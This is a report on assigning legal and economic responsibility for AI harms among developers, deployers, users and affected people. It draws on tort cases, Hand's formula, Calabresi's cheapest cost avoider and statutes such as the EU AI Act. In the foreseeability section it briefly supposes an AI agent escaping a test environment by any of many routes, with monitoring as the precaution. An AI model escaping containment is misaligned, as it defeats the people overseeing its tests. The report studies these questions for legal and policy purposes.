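# Allocating responsibility for AI harms by who can foresee and prevent them, with lessons from food safety, aviation and finance

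## Who is involved and what responsibility means

Responsibility for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems covers both who must prevent the harm and who must answer for it once it has happened. One principle assigns duties and liability to the parties that can foresee the harm and are able to prevent it. The idea is older than AI. Food producers, airlines and banks all work under rules that divide responsibility among makers, operators, users and regulators. Lawyers and economists use a similar concept, the "cheapest cost avoider", for the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost.

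Assigning responsibility for AI harms to those who can foresee and prevent them is difficult, mainly because several organisations are involved in most systems and each knows and controls different things.

### One system and its parties

A hypothetical case shows the four parties involved. The developer is a company that trains a large language model, a program that learns to generate text from vast amounts of existing text, and sells access to it for almost any purpose. The deployer is a second company, which uses the model to build a customer service agent for utilities. The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions, connects the agent to billing software and decides which actions it may take without approval. The user is an electricity supplier that subscribes to the service and tells the agent to clear a backlog of unpaid accounts. The agent confuses two flats with similar addresses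 and orders the wrong one disconnected. The affected person is the tenant of that flat, who returns from a weekend away to find her refrigerator warm and her insulin spoiled. Her landlord holds the electricity account, so she has no contract with any of the three companies, and she has never used the agent.

The system is an agent, which matters because somebody at the electricity supplier chose the goal but nobody there picked the wrong flat. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic AI as technology whose user sets the goal while the system works out the means, uses other software and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making payments.

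The parties differ in what they typically know and in what they can change:

| Party | What it typically knows | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model's training, test results and known weaknesses; little about particular uses | The model's behaviour, its built-in safeguards, its documentation, who gets access |
| Deployer | The sector it sells to and its own additions; little about the developer's findings or the user's later plans | Instructions, connected tools, permissions, testing for the intended use |
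| User | Its own business and what it wants done; little about weaknesses further up the chain | The goal, the data it feeds in, staff oversight, whether to keep the system running |
| Affected person | Often only the harm, and perhaps not that AI played a part | Very little beforehand; afterwards, a complaint or a lawsuit |
| Regulator | What firms report and what inquiries turn up; little about why a system acted as it did | Rules, disclosure duties, penalties, sometimes whether a service may continue |

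Regulators sometimes stop a service. For example, Italy's data protection authority barred OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT from processing Italian users' personal data until the company had put several protections in place (Brown, 2023, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*).

Reed and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that nobody in the chain fully understands how the whole system works. They give three reasons why a firm at the user's end may be unaware of a risk that arose further up. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how the pieces interact, so it appears only once the system is in use. The tenant's loss could fit any of these. The developer may have had unpublished test results showing that the model mixes up near-identical entries in long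 lists, or it may never have run such a test. Or perhaps the model's error rate was tolerable for most purposes, and the deployer's decision to allow disconnections without approval was tolerable for tidy records, but the supplier's records were untidy.

In theory, the user could negotiate a contractual right to the missing knowledge. Reed and colleagues doubt that this works well in practice, partly because of confidentiality and partly because a buyer has to know what to ask for. Information also has to pass back up the supply chain. The electricity supplier will be the first to hear about wrongful disconnections, but it cannot retrain the model. Brown points out that firms in that position need a way to report problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them. He adds that some small firms that deal directly with customers will lack the power or the access to deal with every risk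 themselves.

An outside regulator wants to know beforehand how a system might act and afterwards why it acted as it did. But according to Reed and colleagues, the outputs of generative AI are hard to predict and reproduce, so one breach gives little indication of whether the same service will go wrong in the same way again.

This is legal analysis, not a survey of what firms know, and it is weakest where one firm fills several roles. If the company that trains a model also builds the agent and sells it directly, the gap between developer and deployer is a failure of internal communication, which is a much weaker excuse. Even then, the company can't be certain what customers will do with the agent. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but would have regulation also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity (its practical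 power to make the harm less likely or less severe). Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though a supplier is unlikely to have wanted this recommendation.

### The same words in different laws

The EU's AI Act assigns the labels in this example differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act, the electricity supplier would therefore be a "deployer", and the two technology companies would both be "providers".

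Colorado uses the term "deployer" in a similar way. Its law on automated decision-making, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers tools that materially influence decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing and lending. According to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Law Definitions and Developer Obligations*, a deployer is a person doing business in the state who deploys such a tool. A bank that scores loan applicants with bought-in software would be one. The main duty between firms, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, is that the developer must give the deployer technical information.

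South Korea's AI Basic Act divides the chain at a different point. In the English text that NYCU, a university in Taiwan, has put online, an "AI deployer" offers products or services using a developer's AI, and a "user" is a person who receives them. Other English versions avoid the word "deployer". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) uses "AI utilization business operators" and warns that the Korean categories do not match the European ones. It is not obvious where the electricity supplier belongs. It receives an AI service, which suggests "user", but ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reads the law as putting a firm that serves its own customers with an off-the-shelf AI system in the business category. DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, complained in 2025, before the Korean government had issued its detailed rules, that the "user" of software for reading medical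 scans might be the software maker, the device manufacturer, the hospital, the doctor or the patient.

The rest of this report defines the roles as in the electricity case. The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer adapts a model or builds it into a service, and offers that service. The user is the person or firm that gives the system its tasks or acts on its output. The affected person is whoever suffers the harm, whether or not they used the system. One firm can be both developer and deployer. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

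### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate the meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The most basic meaning is causal: A was a cause of O. A meets this test if its contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough to produce O. By that test, the developer, the deployer, the electricity supplier and the landlord who let the tenant her flat all caused her loss. Because causation rules out so few actors, most of the arguments are about four further senses of the word.

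The first kind of responsibility is a duty to act before harm occurs, for example by testing a model, restricting what an agent may do, or checking its output. This duty exists whether or not anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty should be clear, fit the context, be achievable for the party that bears it, and not conflict with that party's other duties. Expecting a person to take control of a self-driving car instantaneously does not meet these criteria, because a person cannot do it.

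Moral blame has stricter conditions. According to Porter and colleagues, a party deserves blame only if it was a cause of the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. They hold that the AI system itself cannot deserve blame because it cannot choose to act differently.

Legal liability for loss, the third sense, is backward-looking. It means that a court can order a party to compensate someone, and it arises only after harm has occurred. (Criminal liability, which leads to punishment, is a separate branch.)

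Porter and colleagues leave out public law, so this report adds accountability to a regulator as a fourth. A regulated firm may have to show that it complies with the rules even when no one has sued or been hurt, and its ignorance may not excuse it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output has to answer for it.

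These four can fall on different parties in a single incident. Suppose an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, buys an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, and the developer skipped a test that would have exposed a serious defect. The tool misses a tumour. A hospital doctor had a duty to check the tool's reading and did so competently, but the tumour was too faint for a competent doctor to see. The moral blame belongs to the developer. The patient's legal claim, however, is against the trust, because a trust owes its patients what lawyers call a non-delegable duty, which it cannot escape by blaming a supplier's mistake. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that a party in the trust's position may then seek a contribution from the party at fault. In Brown's sketch of a similar tool, one agency assesses the safety of the device and another the quality of the hospital's care, so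 the developer and the trust would answer to different regulators.

In that example the arrangement helps the patient, since she can sue the institution she dealt with and leave it to pursue the developer. But Porter and colleagues discuss the worry that the person nearest to an accident will absorb liability and blame that belong to others further back. They cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although federal investigators had documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability.

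### The basic rules of liability

English law is a useful example of how liability for loss works because a group of barristers recently examined how it applies to AI. Their statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), deals with unintended harm. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement does not bind any court, and very few cases about AI have reached the courts so far.

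Contracts largely settle responsibility among the companies in the chain, which can agree in advance who bears which losses. The tenant has not agreed to anything, so she needs a rule imposed by law.

The usual basis for a claim is negligence, liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Porter and colleagues list its elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. The tenant might argue that the electricity supplier was careless to let software cut off homes with no human check. She would have a harder time against the developer. Whittaker, a lawyer who advised the drafters, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested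 uses, whereas the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be. But in a tougher passage of the statement, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the drafters find it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. These positions are compatible only because both depend heavily on foreseeability.

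If no one was careless, the tenant may get no compensation. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that when no one is at fault, the person who suffers a loss typically bears it unless a contract provides otherwise.

Strict liability is the main exception, because the claimant has to prove the harm and its cause but not that the defendant was careless. Product liability, the rules under which manufacturers and certain other suppliers answer for defective products, is often strict, though a defective product can also give rise to a negligence claim. In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for death, personal injury and damage to private property, such as spoiled insulin. But the Act applies only to products, and Whittaker reports the drafters' view that it currently covers AI only inside physical goods and that a court is unlikely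 to treat pure software as goods at all. The tenant might have had a strict liability claim if the same error had come from a defective smart meter on her wall, but she probably has none because it came from an agent running on a distant server. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, has said that it intends to review the Act, including this point.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. It does not cover AI agents, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. If a clerk at the electricity supplier had carelessly approved the disconnection, the supplier would be liable. Because no clerk was involved, the tenant has to find carelessness in how people designed, tested or set up the agent, and she is the party least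 able to see that work.

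## The argument for placing duties on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, had much the same problem of proof as the tenant. A bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand while she was putting it in a refrigerator, another employee threw the pieces away, and she could not name anything specific that the bottling company had done wrong. The California Supreme Court still upheld the verdict in her favor in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). The majority reasoned that a jury could infer negligence because carefully handled bottles do not normally explode and the company had controlled both the filling and the inspection.

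Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but found the reasoning roundabout. If juries may find for the consumer whatever evidence of care the company produces, he argued, courts already impose something close to liability without fault and should do it openly. In his view, responsibility should "be fixed wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards" of defective products. A manufacturer can foresee some dangers and keep others from recurring, but the public can do neither. The manufacturer also knows its own factory, so an injured customer can rarely contradict its account of what happened there. It can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, whereas an injury may ruin the person who suffers it.

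Commentators often trace the origin of strict product liability to Traynor's opinion in *Escola* (Chamallas and Finley, 2020, *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno*). Traynor's reasons all led to the same defendant because Coca-Cola's bottler could both check the bottles and insure against the harm. In an AI supply chain, these may be different parties. A small deployer might be able to prevent an error cheaply but be unable to pay for the resulting harm, which a large developer could easily pay for but do little to prevent.

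### A formula for care

Three years later, Judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for how much care negligence law requires. The *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, had broken loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew adjusted the barge's mooring lines. It struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been on board, he could have found the leak and called two tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

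In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose on a given day and would do $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $500. Its owner is negligent for leaving it unattended if an attendant would have cost $300, but not if one would have cost $600. The court held that the *Anna C*'s owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

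The formula tests one party's precautions at a time, so several parties can fail it over the same accident, and it offers no way to choose among them. Economists who took up the subject in the 1960s made that choice the central question. *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment* says that until then, people thought the only relevant economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims.

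### Coase and Calabresi

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the usual picture in which one party harms another and the law should restrain the first. Protecting the victim also imposes a cost on someone. If a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, more meat means less grain, and the effect on the value of total output depends on whether the extra meat is worth more than the lost grain.

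He then showed that, if bargaining cost nothing, the liability rule would change only how wealth was divided between the rancher and the farmer, not the size of the herd. In his example, adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he pays that $3. If he is not, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money by keeping a third. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than that.

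In practice, bargaining has transaction costs, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that economists were more interested in Coase's opening sections than in the later ones, where these costs make legal rules matter. The tenant in the electricity case could not have paid the developer to test its model for address errors, because she did not know the developer existed. When the parties cannot make such a deal, a court or legislature has to decide who bears the burden, and it can try to choose the party that would have taken the precaution if a deal had been possible.

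Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, named the party that can prevent harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider." In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, he defined it as the party that an arbitrary person, if made to bear the cost of the accidents, would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" into behaving differently. This depends on both how much a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents, so the cheapest cost avoider isn't necessarily the party whose precautions cost the least. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists the same idea, allocating responsibility to the least-cost avoider, among the factors that shape the design of AI policy.

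Two years after the book, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a test that courts could use. They began with a fault in Hand's approach. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a careless victim recovers nothing. Suppose the injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. The injurer knows that the victim will either prevent the accident or lose any lawsuit for failing to, so the injurer does nothing. The victim spends $50, and society pays $45 more than necessary.

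Under their own test, the court decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court leaves that party to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost, and makes it bear the loss whether or not it was careless. When one party is better at judging the risk and another is better at acting on it, the court has to weigh the two advantages against each other.

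They illustrated this with a product that makes one user in a million lose a leg. A clear warning does little good, because users cannot tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a way to identify the people at risk, so it should bear the loss. If it then sells a test kit with the product, the user may become the right party to bear the loss. A cosmetics user who tests positive can buy another brand, but a patient whose life depends on a drug has no such choice, so the drug's manufacturer should probably still bear the loss, even if the kit is accurate.

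A deployer can do much more with a list of the record types that a language model confuses, and a test for finding them in the deployer's own data, than with a general warning that the model "may make mistakes".

### Care and the amount of activity

Hand's formula and Calabresi and Hirschoff's test both concern precautions. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how much care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. Even a careful driver is more likely to hit a pedestrian over 20,000 miles than over 5,000.

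In his basic model, an injurer chooses a level of care *x* and a level of activity *y*. The benefit to the injurer, after the cost of care, is *a*(*x*, *y*). Each unit of activity causes an expected loss *l*(*x*), which falls as care rises. Social welfare is then

*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*).

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every loss, so its profit equals *W* and it chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for everyone. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing, so it expands its activity until another unit brings it no further benefit, ignoring the harm that careful activity still does.

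Even with every reasonable safeguard, the electricity supplier's agent might cause $30 of expected harm for each thousand accounts it handles, while the supplier gains $20 from giving it another thousand. Under negligence, the supplier would not have to pay for that harm, so it would go ahead, and society would lose $10 overall. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $30, so it would leave those accounts to its clerks. This difference matters more for AI than for many products because having software repeat a task a million times costs little.

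Strict liability does best in this model when victims can do nothing to protect themselves. Shavell proved that when they can, no liability rule of the usual kind leads both injurers and victims to behave optimally. Each side would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore all the losses, and they cannot both do so. His example is a man with a power mower who expects compensation for any injury and so has no reason to mow less often. A firm that uses an AI service for everything, confident that the deployer will pay for mistakes, is in the same position. The tenant's position is different because she could hardly have reduced her exposure to an agent she had never heard of.

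When the potential victims are a business's own customers, whether it takes care without liability depends on what they know about the risk. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, if diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses business even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to clean. Strict liability gives it a reason whether or not diners understand the risk, at least for losses that money can compensate.

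The model leaves out the cost of lawsuits and risk aversion, and it assumes that courts can tell whether someone took due care. These are large simplifications for AI, where establishing what due care was might take years of expert evidence. Legal scholars still disagree about which rule suits AI. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for the development and release of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would replace negligence claims over some physical harms with a scheme like workers' compensation, but reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI.

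### A worked example

In an invented example, a fault in a language model causes $10m of expected harm a year across everything built on it. The developer could fix the model, 100 deployers could install filters for bad outputs, or a million users could check the outputs by hand.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer repairs the model | $2m | $8m (80%) | $6m |
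| Deployers install filters | $5m | $6m (60%) | $1m |
| Users check outputs | $5m | $5m (50%) | $0 |
| Developer discloses known faults, then deployers install filters | $1.1m | $9m (90%) | $7.9m |

If the developer doesn't share what it knows, the repair is clearly the best single measure. Also adding filters would be wasteful, because if they remove 60% of the remaining harm, they would prevent another $1.2m of harm at a cost of $5m.

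In the last row, the developer spends $0.1m on telling deployers which faults it has found. The deployers no longer have to guard against everything, so their filters cost $1m instead of $5m and catch more. The net gain rises to $7.9m, and the repair is no longer worthwhile, since it would cost $2m to remove 80% of the remaining $1m of harm. The deployers had been a poor choice only because they did not know what to look for, so sharing that knowledge changes who should act.

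The outcome in this example also depends heavily on bargaining. If the developer is liable for all the harm, repairing the model costs it $4m, made up of $2m for the work and $2m for the harm that remains. Disclosing the faults and paying for the deployers' filters would cost it $2.1m. It will choose the filters if reaching agreement with 100 deployers costs less than the $1.9m difference, or $19,000 each, and if it trusts them to keep the filters running.

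If the deployers are liable instead, they face $9m in costs without the developer's information ($5m for filters and $4m for harm) and $2m with it. They should be willing to pay up to $7m for a document that costs $0.1m to produce. But as Reed and colleagues point out about contracts, a buyer has to know what to ask for. Combining the deployers' liability with a legal duty on the developer to disclose the faults it knows of would achieve the same result without relying on the deployers to guess that the document exists.

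There may be no single cheapest avoider, because the best arrangement here needs two parties to contribute. A developer that faced no duty or liability would have little reason to spend even the $0.1m. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, one that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in prevention.

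### Two arguments for the same principle

The argument from efficiency runs as follows:

1. Rules about responsibility should keep the total of two costs as low as possible: the harm that occurs and the effort that goes into preventing it.
2. People and companies take a precaution when it costs them less than the liability it saves them.
3. Some parties can reduce a given harm more cheaply than others, and courts or legislators can usually tell which.
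4. Private bargaining will not reliably move the burden to those parties.

It follows that the law should place the burden on them from the start.

The aim of keeping total costs low is a value judgement, and many people will find it incomplete. It treats a dollar lost by the tenant the same as a dollar lost by the developer. Coase's rancher and farmer end up with the same herd under either rule, but one of them is poorer, and the argument does not address whether that is fair.

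The standard rationale for product liability in the United States is that companies respond to it. In theory, according to an article in Lawfare, the prospect of damages leads producers to test products and add precautions before launch, as long as each precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. The theory fails for a company that cannot afford the damages, which is one reason for regulation and compulsory insurance.

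The claim about bargaining is strongest for strangers such as the tenant. Customers do have contracts, but these may make matters worse. According to *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), users seldom read or understand the terms on which companies offer AI tools, though the terms can shift legal risks and rule out entire grounds for a lawsuit. The study also found some surprisingly user-friendly terms. Still, a company that can shift liability to customers through a document they do not read has not paid them to accept it, whereas Coase's farmer would have insisted on payment. The remaining claim, that someone can identify the cheapest avoiders, is the hardest to defend, and the objection about measurement challenges it.

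The fairness argument starts from two of Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral blame: the party could have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. A party that met both conditions, owed others some care, and did nothing let them suffer an injury it could have prevented. If legal burdens should follow blame, they should fall on such parties. The step from blame to legal burden is contestable, because the law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault.

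The efficiency and fairness arguments usually place duties on the same parties, because knowledge and control make prevention cheap. But the efficiency argument compares parties, so a developer that could prevent a harm for $2m has no duty to do so if a deployer could prevent it equally well for $1m. The fairness argument sets a threshold that any number of parties can meet. In the worked example, a developer that knows of the faults and keeps quiet is to blame for the harm, even though filters at the deployers are the best remedy. A deployer that had no way of learning about the faults is not to blame. Both arguments support a duty to disclose, so that duty is the example's least controversial conclusion.

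### Costs that nobody can measure

Calabresi and Hirschoff cite an earlier case in which Hand warned that the elements of his formula are practically impossible to quantify. Professor Rizzo went further, according to a summary of his work, *The Economics of Strict Liability*. He held that there is no objective measure of social cost, that technological change makes the future too uncertain, and that efficiency is therefore an impossible goal for accident law. He wanted strict liability because courts would not have to look for the cheaper cost avoider.

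AI makes the measurements harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, especially because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. The tenant's lawyer could probably establish the price of insulin, but would find it harder to estimate how likely a given model is to confuse two addresses before anyone has looked for the error.

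Calabresi and Hirschoff reply that a court only has to rank the parties. Judging which party is better informed about the risks and the alternatives is easier than putting a figure on every accident and precaution. The worked example gives some support to this. The developer's repair would have to cost $7m, three and a half times the estimate, before the deployers' original filters became an equally good option, so even quite rough figures would give the right ranking.

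However, the ranking changed completely once disclosure, the cheapest item in the example, became an option. Overlooking an option can distort the analysis more than a bad estimate, and the developer is the party most likely to know of the option. The ranking can also go out of date. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine who should be liable when an AI system presents a falsehood as fact. It finds that the best choice between the developer and the operator may change as the technology improves, and that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. A legislator who names the responsible party in a statute should therefore expect to revisit the choice.

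Rizzo's alternative, strict liability, has the same problem. When one driver hits one pedestrian, the driver is the obvious one to hold liable. But when a developer, a deployer and a user have all contributed to a harm, somebody has to decide which of them is strictly liable, and it is hard to see how to do that well without comparing what each could have prevented.

### Cheap prevention without blame

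The party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that their test can place the loss on a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution, or leave it with an innocent victim. In their example, a baseball fan who chooses a seat without a protective screen is better placed than the club to decide whether the view is worth the risk of a ball to the head.

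This may seem to punish the innocent if you think liability should follow blame. One reply, drawing on the senses of responsibility that Porter and colleagues distinguish, is that an order to pay compensation is not a finding of moral fault. As Traynor pointed out, a company that knows it will have to pay can also insure itself and raise its prices. Logue similarly argues that where the remaining risk of physical harm from AI is insurable, the enterprise can reasonably be made to provide the cover through the price of its product.

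This works better for companies than for individuals. The tenant could easily have left her insulin with a neighbour, so a crude reading would make her the cheapest avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test would not select her, because she had no reason to expect a disconnection and so was in no position to weigh the risk. Requiring a party to be able to judge the danger, as well as act on it, prevents most unfair results, but not all. A legislature may reasonably decide that people who are affected by a system but have no say in its use should not bear the loss, even when they could have guarded against it.

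*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if culpability were the main criterion for responsibility, the companies that design and operate agents could excuse themselves by pointing to the agents' relative autonomy. A naive use of the law of agency, the rules on when one person answers for another's acts, could even reward operators for failing to control their software. An electricity supplier that let its agent disconnect homes without supervision would then be better off than one that read each order and occasionally missed a mistake. Firms would also have a reason not to look for problems if ignorance protected them from blame.

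Blame is a better guide to who deserves punishment than to who should pay for ordinary losses. But when two parties could have prevented a harm at similar cost and only one was careless, there is no efficiency reason to spare the careless one.

### Deliberate misuse

A person who uses an AI system to commit fraud could have prevented the harm at no cost by not committing the fraud. The principle therefore seems to make users responsible for any deliberate harm and to excuse the developer and the deployer.

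The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related argument against a US Senate bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. The bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Cato argues that a brokerage with its own compliance team can avoid violations more cheaply than the developer of a general-purpose model. Even an individual can probably buy legal advice about one planned transaction for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation. Cato also expects lawyers to pursue the developer simply because it has more money. It concedes that one clearly liable party might make the legal system cheaper to run, but thinks the poor incentives would outweigh the savings.

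The argument is convincing for a regulated brokerage, which knows the rules, has assets, and will still be in business when the regulator investigates. It is much weaker for an anonymous fraudster. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires a realistic view of who will weigh the costs and act on them, and liability will not deter someone who expects never to be caught. In Calabresi's thought experiment, bribing the fraudster to stop would be well worth the money, but nobody knows whom to pay. The best party that the law can influence may then be the deployer that opens accounts without checking identities, or the developer that could train the model to refuse.

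A company's ban on a use does not settle who should be liable for the harm either. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe that many of the uses manufacturers prohibit are predictable. They would not hold a mower's manufacturer liable to a user who drives it along the pavement, because that use is so unusual that the user can judge the risk better. But a label telling people not to mow among rocks should not protect the manufacturer from liability to a passer-by hit by a stone, because people will mow there anyway. A ban on fraud in an AI company's terms is similar to the label about rocks, since some users will predictably ignore it.

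Developers can prevent innocent errors more reliably than deliberate misuse, because a determined misuser looks for a way around each safeguard. Strict safeguards also obstruct legitimate users. A model that refused every request to draft a persuasive email would prevent some fraud, but it would turn away far too many honest users. The case for placing a duty on the developer is therefore stronger when the possible harm is severe and the safeguard interferes with few honest uses.

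*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims over misuse by their users. It also considers limiting full protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500m of property damage. Above that, the law might presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, or the developer might have no protection. The efficiency argument supports such a threshold, because hardly any user could pay for a loss that large, and the threat of liability gives people little reason to avoid losses far larger than everything they own.

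## What a party can be expected to foresee

A party can guard only against risks that it knows of or could discover. Anyone who moors barges in a busy harbour has some idea how often they break loose, so the owner of the *Anna C* could roughly estimate the *P* in Hand's formula. Perhaps nobody had ever made such an estimate for the agent that cut off the wrong flat. Whether that excuses the developer depends on how hard it should have looked for the risk and on exactly what it had to foresee.

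### Degrees of knowledge

Suppose the tenant sues the developer, which replies that it did not know its model confused similar addresses. She might prove that it had actual knowledge of the fault, for instance from an internal test report. Failing that, she might prove that it should have known, because competent developers were already aware that models mix up near-identical entries in long lists. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and it does not depend on what anyone at the company knew. If the whole industry was unaware of the fault but a week of testing would have revealed it, she has to argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

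Hand's reasoning also applies to that argument, with the cost of looking for a fault as the burden. Suppose a $50,000 test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault that would do $2m of damage if left alone and cost $200,000 to repair. Finding the fault saves $1.8m, so the test is worth $180,000 on average, and a developer that skips it is careless. If the chance were only 1%, the test would be worth $18,000 and skipping it would be reasonable, even if the fault later appeared.

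Courts usually decide what someone should have known by asking what an ordinary reasonable person would have anticipated. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, quotes the legal scholar Fowler Harper, who in 1931 traced such foresight to general experience and common sense. She objects that people have no such common sense about AI. They predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and many experiences, and they wrongly expect to predict software that imitates human conversation in the same way. Users and affected people are therefore badly placed to foresee what a model will do. Developers could learn much more by testing, but Rane argues that they currently have the least incentive to do so, which is the paradox of her title.

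In the litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and stepped in. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, so Rane is only partly right that it found this argument unconvincing. The jurors evidently thought that a driver should foresee some failures of a driving system and that its maker should foresee that drivers will trust it too much.

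### How the description changes the answer

Before the accident, someone could have described the risk to the tenant as "the agent makes a mistake", as "the agent disconnects the wrong customer", or as "the agent confuses two flats on a weekend when the tenant is away and has insulin in the refrigerator". Each description adds conditions to the one before, so the event it describes is less probable. Changing the amount of detail can therefore make any accident seem either predictable or too improbable for anyone to have expected. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects both sides in AI lawsuits to exploit this, with injured people describing the risk in general terms and developers emphasizing the novelty of the particular chain of events.

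Whether British judges find a harm foreseeable can depend on how broadly they describe it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards because of an unexpected chemical change and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because it considered a splash foreseeable but an eruption a different kind of accident. If the judges had asked only whether burns from hot liquid were foreseeable, the worker would probably have won.

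A sensible way to decide how specifically to describe a harm is to start from the precaution that the claimant says was missing. Most precautions block many routes to a harm, so the relevant probability is the total across those routes. If an agent could get out of a test environment in 1,000 ways, each with a one in 10,000 chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that it gets out somehow is 10%. Nobody could predict which route it would take, but a firm doesn't need to know the route if it watches the agent's connections and stops the test at the first sign of trouble.

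The warning that "an agent may gain unauthorised access" is specific enough for a party to decide whether to monitor the agent, but "AI may do harm" is too vague, because the only precaution it suggests is not using AI.

### The dispute over AI errors

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the American law professor Andrew Selbst argued that many AI errors fall outside what negligence law treats as foreseeable. A doctor may know that a tool misreads some fraction of X-rays but have no way of telling which ones, and hospitals often want such a tool because it finds patterns that people miss. Knowing the error rate therefore does not help her take more care with a particular patient.

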